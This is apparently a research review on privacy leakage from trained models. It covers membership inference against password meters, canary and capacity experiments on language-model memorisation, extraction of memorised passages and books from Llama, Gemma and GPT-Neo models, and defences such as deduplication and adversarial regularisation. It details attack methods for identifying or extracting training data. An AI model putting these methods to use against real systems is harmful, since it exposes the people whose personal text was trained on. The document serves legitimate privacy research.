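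They tested this on 100,000 people with at least two leaked passwords each, giving the attacker one password to help guess another. Skipping the passwords recovered from FLA raised the share of accounts broken within ten guesses from 10.76% to 11.27%. After 100 guesses, the share was slightly lower than without skipping. They assumed that the site had rejected every password the meter rated as weak, so the real benefit to an attacker may be smaller.

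The paper's headline figure is a 5.84% relative increase in compromised accounts, from 10.61% to 11.23%. This figure is for Zxcvbn, a rule-based meter that ships with a list of common passwords anyone can read, so no membership inference was required.

### Adding noise to one meter

The eight meters in the comparison differ in many ways, but AdaptivePSM, designed by Castelluccia and colleagues, has a setting that changes only the amount of noise in its table of counts. Without noise, the table could reveal an unusual password. For example, "!\*(%$.&" contains three overlapping five-character sequences that almost nobody else uses, and an attacker with the table could join them up. To prevent this, each time the meter adds a password, it also goes through every possible sequence and, with a small probability $\gamma$, adds one to its count.

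Xu and colleagues tested three values of $\gamma$, again with the XATO passwords. The second column is $\gamma$ multiplied by 32.6 million, the number of RockYou passwords.

| $\gamma$ | Average amount added to each count | Accuracy | Attack F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 163 | 0.853 | 0.895 |
| 0.00005 | 1,629 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| 0.0005 | 16,291 | 0.651 | 0.796 |

Adding more noise reduced both leakage and accuracy, and accuracy fell more for each further reduction in leakage. The first tenfold increase in noise lowered accuracy by 0.039 and F1 by 0.030, while the second lowered them by 0.163 and 0.069. The same pattern appeared with the Chinese passwords, though accuracy fell less. Xu and colleagues themselves describe this setting as a trade-off. Their broader claim therefore holds for choosing between designs, where a more accurate meter may leak more or less, but not for deciding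 how much noise to add to AdaptivePSM.

Some of the fall in F1 may have the same cause as the fall in accuracy. Even at the lightest setting, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 13, while a password used by one person adds only one to the count of each of its sequences. That person's contribution is already hard to detect, yet F1 is still 0.895. The attack is probably mostly detecting popularity, and a noisier meter measures popularity less accurately. Noise also protects individual passwords. Castelluccia and colleagues prove a limit on average leakage that tightens as $\gamma$ rises.

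Changing a meter's design can achieve more than changing the amount of noise. FuzzyPSM was more accurate than AdaptivePSM at its noisiest setting and slightly less exposed, as measured by F1. AdaptivePSM at its least noisy setting also beat the plain 4-gram model on both measures. A little noise could improve accuracy by giving unseen sequences a probability above zero, but this comparison doesn't show that it does, because the two meters may differ in other ways.

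For neural meters, Xu and colleagues suggest raising the *temperature*, a number that makes the network's predictions less confident as it increases. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 roughly halved the attack's recall against FLA, from 44% to 21% with the Chinese passwords and from 12% to 6% with XATO. Against IPPSM, recall fell from 34% to 30% with the Chinese passwords but rose from 52% to 54% with XATO. The change affects only the meter's outputs, so an attacker who has downloaded the network can set the temperature back to 1.

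## Language models trained for memorisation experiments

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its training text can run to trillions of tokens, and usually includes names, addresses and personal remarks that people have posted online. To measure how much of this a model retains, researchers train their own models, so that they know which documents were included and can vary the number of copies of each document, the amount of other text and the size of the model.

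### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted invented secrets, called *canaries*, in training text. A typical one was "the random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the text helps a model predict those nine digits, and learning them doesn't help it predict anything else. To score a canary, the tester ranks every possible number by the probability the model gives it:

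$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible canaries}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted one})$$

With a billion possible numbers, exposure ranges from 0 to about 30. At an exposure of 10, the planted number is in the most likely thousandth of candidates, and at about 30 it is the most likely candidate.

Carlini and colleagues added one canary containing a number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 weights. The model assigned the canary a higher probability than any other candidate. A search guided by the model's probabilities recovered the number in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every candidate. The same method extracted three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees.

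Overfitting in the usual sense didn't cause this memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model on only a twentieth of the news text, held-out loss was lowest after 10 passes through the data and then rose. Exposure climbed until then and was slightly lower by the end of training, so the model memorised the canary while it was still getting better at predicting new text. Penalising large weights reduced the overfitting but left exposure unchanged.

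High accuracy didn't require memorising the canary either. In a further test, Carlini and colleagues planted a canary five times in Wikipedia text and trained many models on it with different settings. The most accurate model memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, but others that were almost as accurate memorised it much less. Feldman's argument for memorisation doesn't apply here, because no future text resembles a random number. Training still lowers the loss on the canary, because the procedure doesn't distinguish useful details from useless ones.

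The amount of other training text strongly affected memorisation. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on over a billion sequences. They found no sign that it had memorised canaries that appeared only once, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10.

### Larger models memorise sooner

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, compared models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely continuation of the training text before it. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorise 90% of the tokens, and they generally memorised a larger share before held-out loss began to rise.

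This measure is accuracy on the training text, so it includes words that any good model would guess. A larger model would score higher even on text it had not trained on. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much more of the training text the larger models retained, although no language model gets close to 90% on ordinary new text.

The models reached high accuracy on nouns and numbers sooner than on verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that nouns and numbers act as identifiers for particular passages. They are also the words most likely to be sensitive.

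To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of held-out text and then returned to the usual training data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, ending higher for larger models. The model would have some of that remaining accuracy even with no memory of the batch. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) instead measured how much better models did on benchmark questions they had trained on than on similar unseen ones, and found that this advantage could disappear completely. It attributes the disagreement partly to the training data, since many earlier experiments repeated the same text while its own models kept training on new text.

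### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorisation from general skill by measuring both in bits. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store with the model's help, so a better prediction means a shorter file. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The *unintended memorisation* of a text $x$ is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond the reference:

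$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\big(p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x)\big)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the passage is a sum that both models can work out, the memorisation score is zero, even though the trained model can produce the answer. The score depends on the reference model, because with a weak reference the trained model's general skill counts as memorisation.

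To find the most a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per token. A model could encode a string in fewer bits only by memorising some of it. Small models stored everything when there were few strings. With more strings, the total stored stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

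A repeat of the experiment used web text with duplicates removed. Memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the data filled the model's capacity, and then fell. Loss on held-out text rose as the data approached capacity and fell quickly beyond it. One explanation is that a model with no room to store passages separately has to rely on patterns that many passages share, and those patterns also help it predict new text. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the successful completions came from predictable text rather than memorisation.

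Morris and colleagues also fitted a scaling law that predicts the F1 score of membership inference with a simple loss threshold. Here, a perfect attack scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The score stays near 1 while the dataset is small relative to the model's capacity, then falls towards 0.5 along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows. They tested the law on two models much larger than those used to fit it. The table converts the dataset sizes from these tests to tokens per parameter, at 64 tokens per sequence.

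| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law predicted the right direction but was off by up to nine points in the middle of the curve. By 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts results close to random guessing, and developers now usually train on 100 or more tokens per parameter.

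### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

One of the Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8\times10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8\times10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Spread evenly over the training text, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. The model can't have stored more than a tiny part of its training text word for word. (The capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it here assumes that it holds for a model 400 times larger.)

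But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Suppose that storing a 50-token passage takes 150 bits in addition to general knowledge of the language. If the model used 1% of its capacity for such passages, it could store almost two million of them.

The model is especially likely to use this space for repeated text. Storing the passage takes 150 bits however many times it appears, but saves 150 bits for each appearance in the training data, or 150,000 bits if it appears 1,000 times. Unusual text also tends to have a high loss at first, so one training step on it can change the weights more than a step on a predictable sentence. A model can therefore reproduce some passages exactly, as released models do, even though the average is 0.002 bits.

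### Weak attacks, or little to find?

The law's prediction agrees with early tests on larger models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks that require no new reference models. The target models had up to 12 billion parameters and had trained for about one pass on the Pile, a public collection of text. On models trained on a deduplicated version, AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, a loss threshold scored 0.52 against the largest model, and a comparison with another developer's model scored 0.58.

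Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7, often using members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones written more than three years later, the AUC of the reference attack rose from 0.58 to 0.80, because the attack was partly detecting the articles' dates.

Even in a fair comparison, a document outside the training data may share most of its text with the training data. On average, a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in unseen code. This overlap makes it less clear what should count as a leak in a membership test. Duan and colleagues took training documents and replaced one random token in each. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members, the reference attack flagged fewer than 1%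 of these edited documents, although almost all of their content had been in the training data.

The poor results could mean that the models leaked little or that the attacks were weak. Hayes and colleagues investigated this by running LiRA with far more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. In the main comparison, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio known as Chinchilla scaling.

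| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every size, although the law of Morris and colleagues predicts that a loss-threshold attack would almost never succeed at this ratio. Weak attacks therefore caused some of the earlier failure, but even LiRA never reached 0.7.

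Leakage didn't rise steadily with model size, and Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, or that a different ratio of data to parameters would give steadier results. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack. In the first comparison, the larger models also had more data, which may have offset the effect of their size.

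Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters for either one pass over a full dataset or two passes over half of it, so the total number of tokens processed was the same. The attack's AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. After the first pass over the half dataset, it was only 0.628, so the increase came from repeating the documents, not from having fewer of them. At very low false-positive rates, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass.

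Documents that were easy to identify as part of the training set were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were. But an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these 713.

### One document in a real training run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what a single exposure leaves behind in a model built with a full commercial-style recipe. OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. The institute published the data, the code and the order in which the model processed the text. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat the final stage with a small change:

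1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matching each pair by source, length and how hard the model found them before the final stage.
2. For each pair, they tossed a coin to decide which document to insert and which to leave out.
3. They trained on the original data in the original order, replacing about 0.2% of it with the chosen documents.
4. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data without the replacements.

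The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document in each pair was added to the training data, as a single copy. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, compared with its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but documents varied so much that this gain was rarely enough to identify an inserted document. With the institute's model as a reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

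No real attacker would have such a good reference, but the institute had also released a run trained on the same data in a different order, and using that as the reference worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Attacks without a reference scored between about 0.52 and 0.57. This supports the conclusion from Hayes and colleagues' experiments that attacks that use little compute miss evidence, but even strong attacks find little when a model trains on a document only once.

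Results for individual kinds of text differed widely from the average. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they identified 52% of the question-and-answer posts used in training at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers. Collections were much easier to identify than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted document in each pair. A publisher with thousands of articles could therefore have good evidence that a model trained on them, even when no single article is identifiable, provided it also has comparable articles that the model didn't train on.

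Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data became about 4% more likely per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. Training on a particular paper added a smaller increase of 2.3%. Without matched non-members, someone comparing the two models could easily mistake better knowledge of scientific writing for evidence of membership.

### More copies, or more of everything else

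Banaei and colleagues also inserted some papers several times. The average effect on a paper's probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs.

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) also varied the amount of surrounding text. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They trained a standard version of each model only on ordinary web text, and a second version on web text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these added texts to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts that appeared zero times serve as non-members from the same population.

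The table shows the highest AUC among four cheap attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An attack that is nearly useless against text with one copy can be almost perfect against text with 64.

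With the same number of copies of a passage, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. Memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the training data, as well as on the number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised more than the smaller ones and needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. A developer who increases model size and data together therefore makes two changes that have opposite effects on leakage.

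The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability. Memorising test questions raised accuracy on those questions, but usually not on unseen questions from the same test. On one language test, models did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never trained on. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that repeating benchmark questions 4 times inflated a model's score on them by about one percentage point, while 144 repeats inflated it by 19. An apparent rise in held-out accuracy can therefore be a sign of leakage, if the supposedly held-out questions were in the training data.

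### Early or late in training

Wei and colleagues also trained models in which the insertions appeared only during part of the run. When they were all in the first quarter, the final model hadn't memorised them. When they were all in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model with the same text spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

The result of Banaei and colleagues is less encouraging. They measured each document's effect at 24 points during the final training stage. The effect rose sharply after the model trained on the document and then faded as other text overwrote it. Documents inserted near the start kept at most 21% of their peak effect, and those near the end kept 82%. But the early documents had a peak almost four times as high, because training changed the weights in larger steps at that point. Multiplying the two gives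 nearly the same final effect:

$$0.0843 \times 0.21 \approx 0.018 \qquad\qquad 0.0217 \times 0.82 \approx 0.018$$

The peaks are in natural-log units per token, so a peak of 0.018 means each token became about 1.8% more likely on average. Early placement therefore gave almost no protection in this run. Step sizes fell steadily to zero during the stage, and another schedule would change the balance. Wei and colleagues' experiment also covered a whole training run, and compared memorisation of passages with many copies. Whether early placement helps probably depends on how the step size changes and how much training follows.

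The traces remained after Banaei and colleagues later used the institute's full training recipe to turn both models into assistants. The average effect was still 89% as large as before.

### Removing duplicates

If duplicates in the training data account for much of the leakage, removing them should reduce it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Existing attacks that detect memorised text performed close to chance on passages without duplicates, and models trained on deduplicated data were considerably more secure against these attacks. Duan and colleagues also found that membership inference was less successful on models trained on the deduplicated Pile than on models trained on the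 original.

A thousandfold increase from ten copies is compatible with the proportional growth that Banaei and colleagues measured, because they measured the average change per token. A model has to get every token right to generate a passage, so small changes multiply. One copy made each token of a scientific paper about 2.3% more likely, which makes a 100-token passage about 10 times as likely. Four copies made each token about 8.4% more likely, and the same passage about 3,000 times as likely. For canaries made of rare tokens, however, *Train Once, Answer All* found that going from 1 copy to 16 only doubled the measured risk, so the growth rate depends heavily on what the tester measures.

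Deduplication doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that it generally leaves *perplexity* on new text unchanged and sometimes improves it. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The deduplicated datasets are also smaller, so training is faster. The paper warns that duplicates shared between the training and test sets raise the test scores of models that memorise. Near-duplicate photographs had a similar effect in the image experiments. A developer who leaves these duplicates in may choose the model that leaks more because it appears more accurate.

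Removing exact copies won't protect a fact that appears in many different wordings. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of repeated ones, and could still extract personal details from the models. When the attacker knew only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases revealed more than the one trained on many exact copies. Varied wording seems to have taught the model the facts instead of a fixed string, so a new question can retrieve them more easily.

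### When the fresh text runs out

More distinct text usually helps both accuracy and privacy. Each new document adds general information about the language and reduces any one document's influence on the weights. Another copy of an old document adds little general information, but it trains the model on that document's details again. Too much repetition can also harm accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in which performance fell significantly when repeated data made up more than 3% of the training text.

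When Hayes and colleagues trained models with 140 million parameters for one pass on datasets of different sizes, LiRA did best at around a million documents, with an AUC of 0.753, and worse with far fewer or far more. With far fewer documents, a model takes fewer training steps and may not learn enough to reveal much. Adding documents also adds people, so the number of people exposed could rise even if the risk to each of them falls.

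A trade-off appears when a developer has run out of suitable new text. Duan and colleagues point out that extra passes over a limited dataset can then improve a model, but they also found that attack success rose steadily with the number of passes. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment with a 140-million-parameter model, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Fine-tuning often creates these conditions, because developers train a general model on a small specialised dataset for several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models significantly more vulnerable to membership inference than pretrained ones. Poor attack results on models trained once on trillions of tokens therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few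 thousand patient notes.

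## Memorised text in released language models

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial language model with and without a given document, so they study what the finished model reproduces. They usually apply the extraction test described earlier to 100-token passages, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix.

A passage counts as *exactly memorised* if all 50 tokens match. Google also counts it as *approximately memorised* if the output is within an edit distance of 10%, or roughly five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. The model's *memorisation rate* is the share of sampled passages that pass. Unlike the memorisation score from the retraining experiments, this rate doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the passage, so some matches could be text the model would have predicted anyway.

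Language models rarely complete a 50-token suffix correctly by guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. The model completed 0.74% of the first group, against a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. That rate came from a single match, on text the model had probably trained on. With 10-token suffixes, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text.

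### Why the test needs the training data

A tester needs the training data to choose prefixes and to check the model's continuations against the original text. Without that data, an early attack on GPT-2 found only about 600 memorised examples from its 40 gigabytes of training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had access to the Pile, the dataset used to train the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and estimated that the model could reproduce at least 1% of it.

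A model can look safe if it is tested for memorisation on text that was mostly absent from its training data. *Gemma* (2024), Google's first report on its Gemma models, compared their memorisation rate with that of the company's older PaLM models. Gemma's rate looked much lower on the text used to test PaLM, but the two families of models had little training data in common. An estimate for Gemma's whole training set put its rate close to PaLM's.

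Even with the right data, the test misses a lot of what a model has memorised. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards repeated passages, the largest model completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context but 65% from 450. The model may also continue with a different piece of training text, which the test doesn't count. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. The test also misses facts that the model can state only in other words, like the personal details that Wei and colleagues extracted after training on paraphrased biographies.

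### Larger models in the same family

Carlini and colleagues compared four models in the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The share of training passages that a model reproduced rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Larger models of this kind also predict new text better, so accuracy and memorisation rose together.

To check whether larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages just because they were better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its completion rate did not rise comparably with model size. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of the increase in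 GPT-Neo was therefore due to memorisation.

The 40% comes from the sample with extra repeated text. In a random sample with 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages and the smallest completed 4%. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 2%.

The pattern held within two other families, but differences between families could be much larger than the effect of size. A 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had removed duplicates, left out parts of the Pile and added other sources. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful data preparation had reduced memorisation or OPT had memorised different text.

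### Later generations of Gemma

Google's own tests on successive Gemma models show the opposite pattern, with memorisation falling as accuracy improved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Gemma 3 models memorise long passages at a much lower rate than Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and two older Google models. It plots the rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001% to 10% but gives no percentages in the text. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the largest Gemma 2 model scored 56.9% and the largest Gemma 3 model scored 67.5%.

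Model size made little difference to memorisation within Gemma 3. The models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same rate, and only the one-billion-parameter model memorised less.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with about a million training passages. They detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, but the rate fell over time. They attribute the fall to changes in architecture and training recipe, though they don't separate the effects of individual changes. They found no memorised passages in VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy on Gemma 2's data.

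A count of zero doesn't rule out memorisation. If the million passages were a simple random sample, the true rate could be as high as three per million (at 95% confidence). The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to 390,000 passages could count as memorised under this test. VaultGemma's formal guarantee doesn't depend on this count, but for an ordinary model, a very low rate could still mean many memorised passages.

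The Gemma 3 team ran a detection tool over the memorised outputs and found no personal information, even though the tool tends to flag too much. But if 0.01% of a million samples were memorised, the tool would have had only 100 outputs to search.

Later models also produce more near-copies for each exact one. In the first Gemma models, approximate matching found about 1.5 times as much memorised text as exact matching. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of larger models, gives a ratio of 14 for Gemini 1.5. The ratio for Gemma 3 was about 24. If these ratios are comparable, counting only exact copies would exaggerate the fall in memorisation from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 by a factor of about 16. However, approximate memorisation also fell, and *Gemini 2.5* reports an overall decline across Google's large models.

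It is unclear whether the decline has continued. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models far more capable than Gemma 3 but gives no memorisation rates. It says only that Google filtered the training data to reduce several risks, including "the risk of recitation".

### How both patterns can hold

The GPT-Neo comparison varied model size and kept the training data the same. The Gemma comparison also covers several sizes, but Google changed the data and the training recipe between generations. If making a model ten times larger doubled its memorisation rate, and better data preparation cut the rate by a factor of 20, a new model with both changes would be larger and probably more accurate, but its memorisation rate would be a tenth of the old one.

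Data preparation alone can substantially reduce memorisation. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web collection with and without duplicates. Among passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. More distinct text and less repetition also reduced memorisation in the controlled experiments described earlier, but Google's reports don't show how much either contributed to the decline in Gemma's memorisation.

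### Books in open-weight models

A memorisation rate is an average over passages, so it can be low even if a model has memorised a few works almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for such works by testing 14 models on 200 books. They chose half the books at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They selected the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

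Instead of checking only the model's most likely output, they calculated the probability of the exact suffix:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the passage's $t$-th token, and the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. A single pass over the real passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the tester doesn't need to generate any text. If each probability is 90%, $p$ is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or an average of one success per 1,000 attempts. This requires a typical token probability of about 87%.

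They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix. The table shows coverage for two novels at stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | $p \ge 1\%$ | $p \ge 10\%$ | $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
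| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, so both novels were in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of *1984* and could generate an almost exact copy of the *Harry Potter* book from its opening words. But most models had memorised little or nothing of most books.

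Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was about 0.6%. If all the books were the same length, a model that had memorised 1,200 of them completely and none of the others would have the same average. The real distribution is less extreme, but the average alone doesn't show this.

Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of the last two haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, and a model can learn famous passages from other websites. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain quotations widely copied online.

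Cooper and colleagues checked that their method wasn't counting lucky guesses by running Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came near the 0.1% threshold. The threshold is therefore cautious, and the results probably understate memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a lower threshold by comparing each book with a later one by the same author. They removed quotations from older works from the later book, then used the highest probability of any remaining suffix to measure how well the model can predict the author's style without memorisation. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in suffixes that someone could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest had probabilities so low that extracting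 them by repeated sampling would take longer than the age of the universe.

The 68.5% figure depends on one comparison book, so its error rate is unknown. With a probability threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure was still 55.6%. A model can therefore retain much more of a text than its users will see.

### Comparing released models

Newer generations of models don't always memorise less. At similar sizes, Meta's Llama 3 models generally memorised more of specific books than Llama 2 models, which memorised more than Llama 1 models. Gemma models showed the opposite trend, so results from one family may not apply to others. The measurements also differ, since Google averaged over its training data while Cooper and colleagues examined individual books. A few books could become more exposed even as the average fell.

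Developers change model size, training data, architecture and training length between releases, so neither history isolates the effect of accuracy. The test passages can change too. If a developer removes software licences and other widely copied text from its training data, the next test will sample fewer such passages, and the memorisation rate could fall even if the model memorises just as much of the remaining text.

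Outsiders can rarely check these explanations. They can't repeat Google's test because Google has not published Gemma's training data. With a closed model, they usually see only what the service returns, not the full token probabilities.

A service can also hide memorisation without removing it. The survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) describes work by Ippolito and colleagues (2022), who found that changing how a model selects its output was enough to prevent exact copying. They proposed approximate matching because the model can still produce a very close copy. An output filter that blocks exact matches could reduce a service's measured rate to zero without changing the weights, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter.

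## Defences that limit leakage, and what they cost in accuracy

Some defences stop known attacks but don't guarantee protection against better ones. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, but training with it usually reduces accuracy more. The two approaches are hard to compare because a defence without a guarantee can look safe when it has only been tested against weak attacks.

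### Training against a simulated attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trained classifiers alongside a second network that tries to identify the training records. Their method, *adversarial regularisation*, is different from adversarial training, which alters the inputs. The classifier $f$ and the attacker network $h$ have opposing objectives:

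$$\min_f\ \Big(L(f) + \lambda\,\max_h\ G(f,h)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $G$ measures the attacker's success, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight privacy gets. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Give the attacker network the classifier's outputs and the correct labels for a mix of training records and *reference records*. The reference records come from the same population, but the classifier doesn't learn to label them. The attacker network learns to tell the two groups apart.
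2. Adjust the classifier to reduce both its own loss and the attacker's success.

The table shows the results in percent. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the accuracy of the simple attack in Yeom and colleagues' theorem. That attack classifies a record as a member whenever the defended classifier labels it correctly, so with equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap.

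| Dataset and network | Test accuracy, before → after | Reported attack accuracy, before → after | Simple attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 80.1 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 51.6 | 57.9 |
| Texas-100 | 51.9 → 47.5 | 63.0 → 51.0 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7 → 43.6 | 53.2 → 50.7 | 61.4 |
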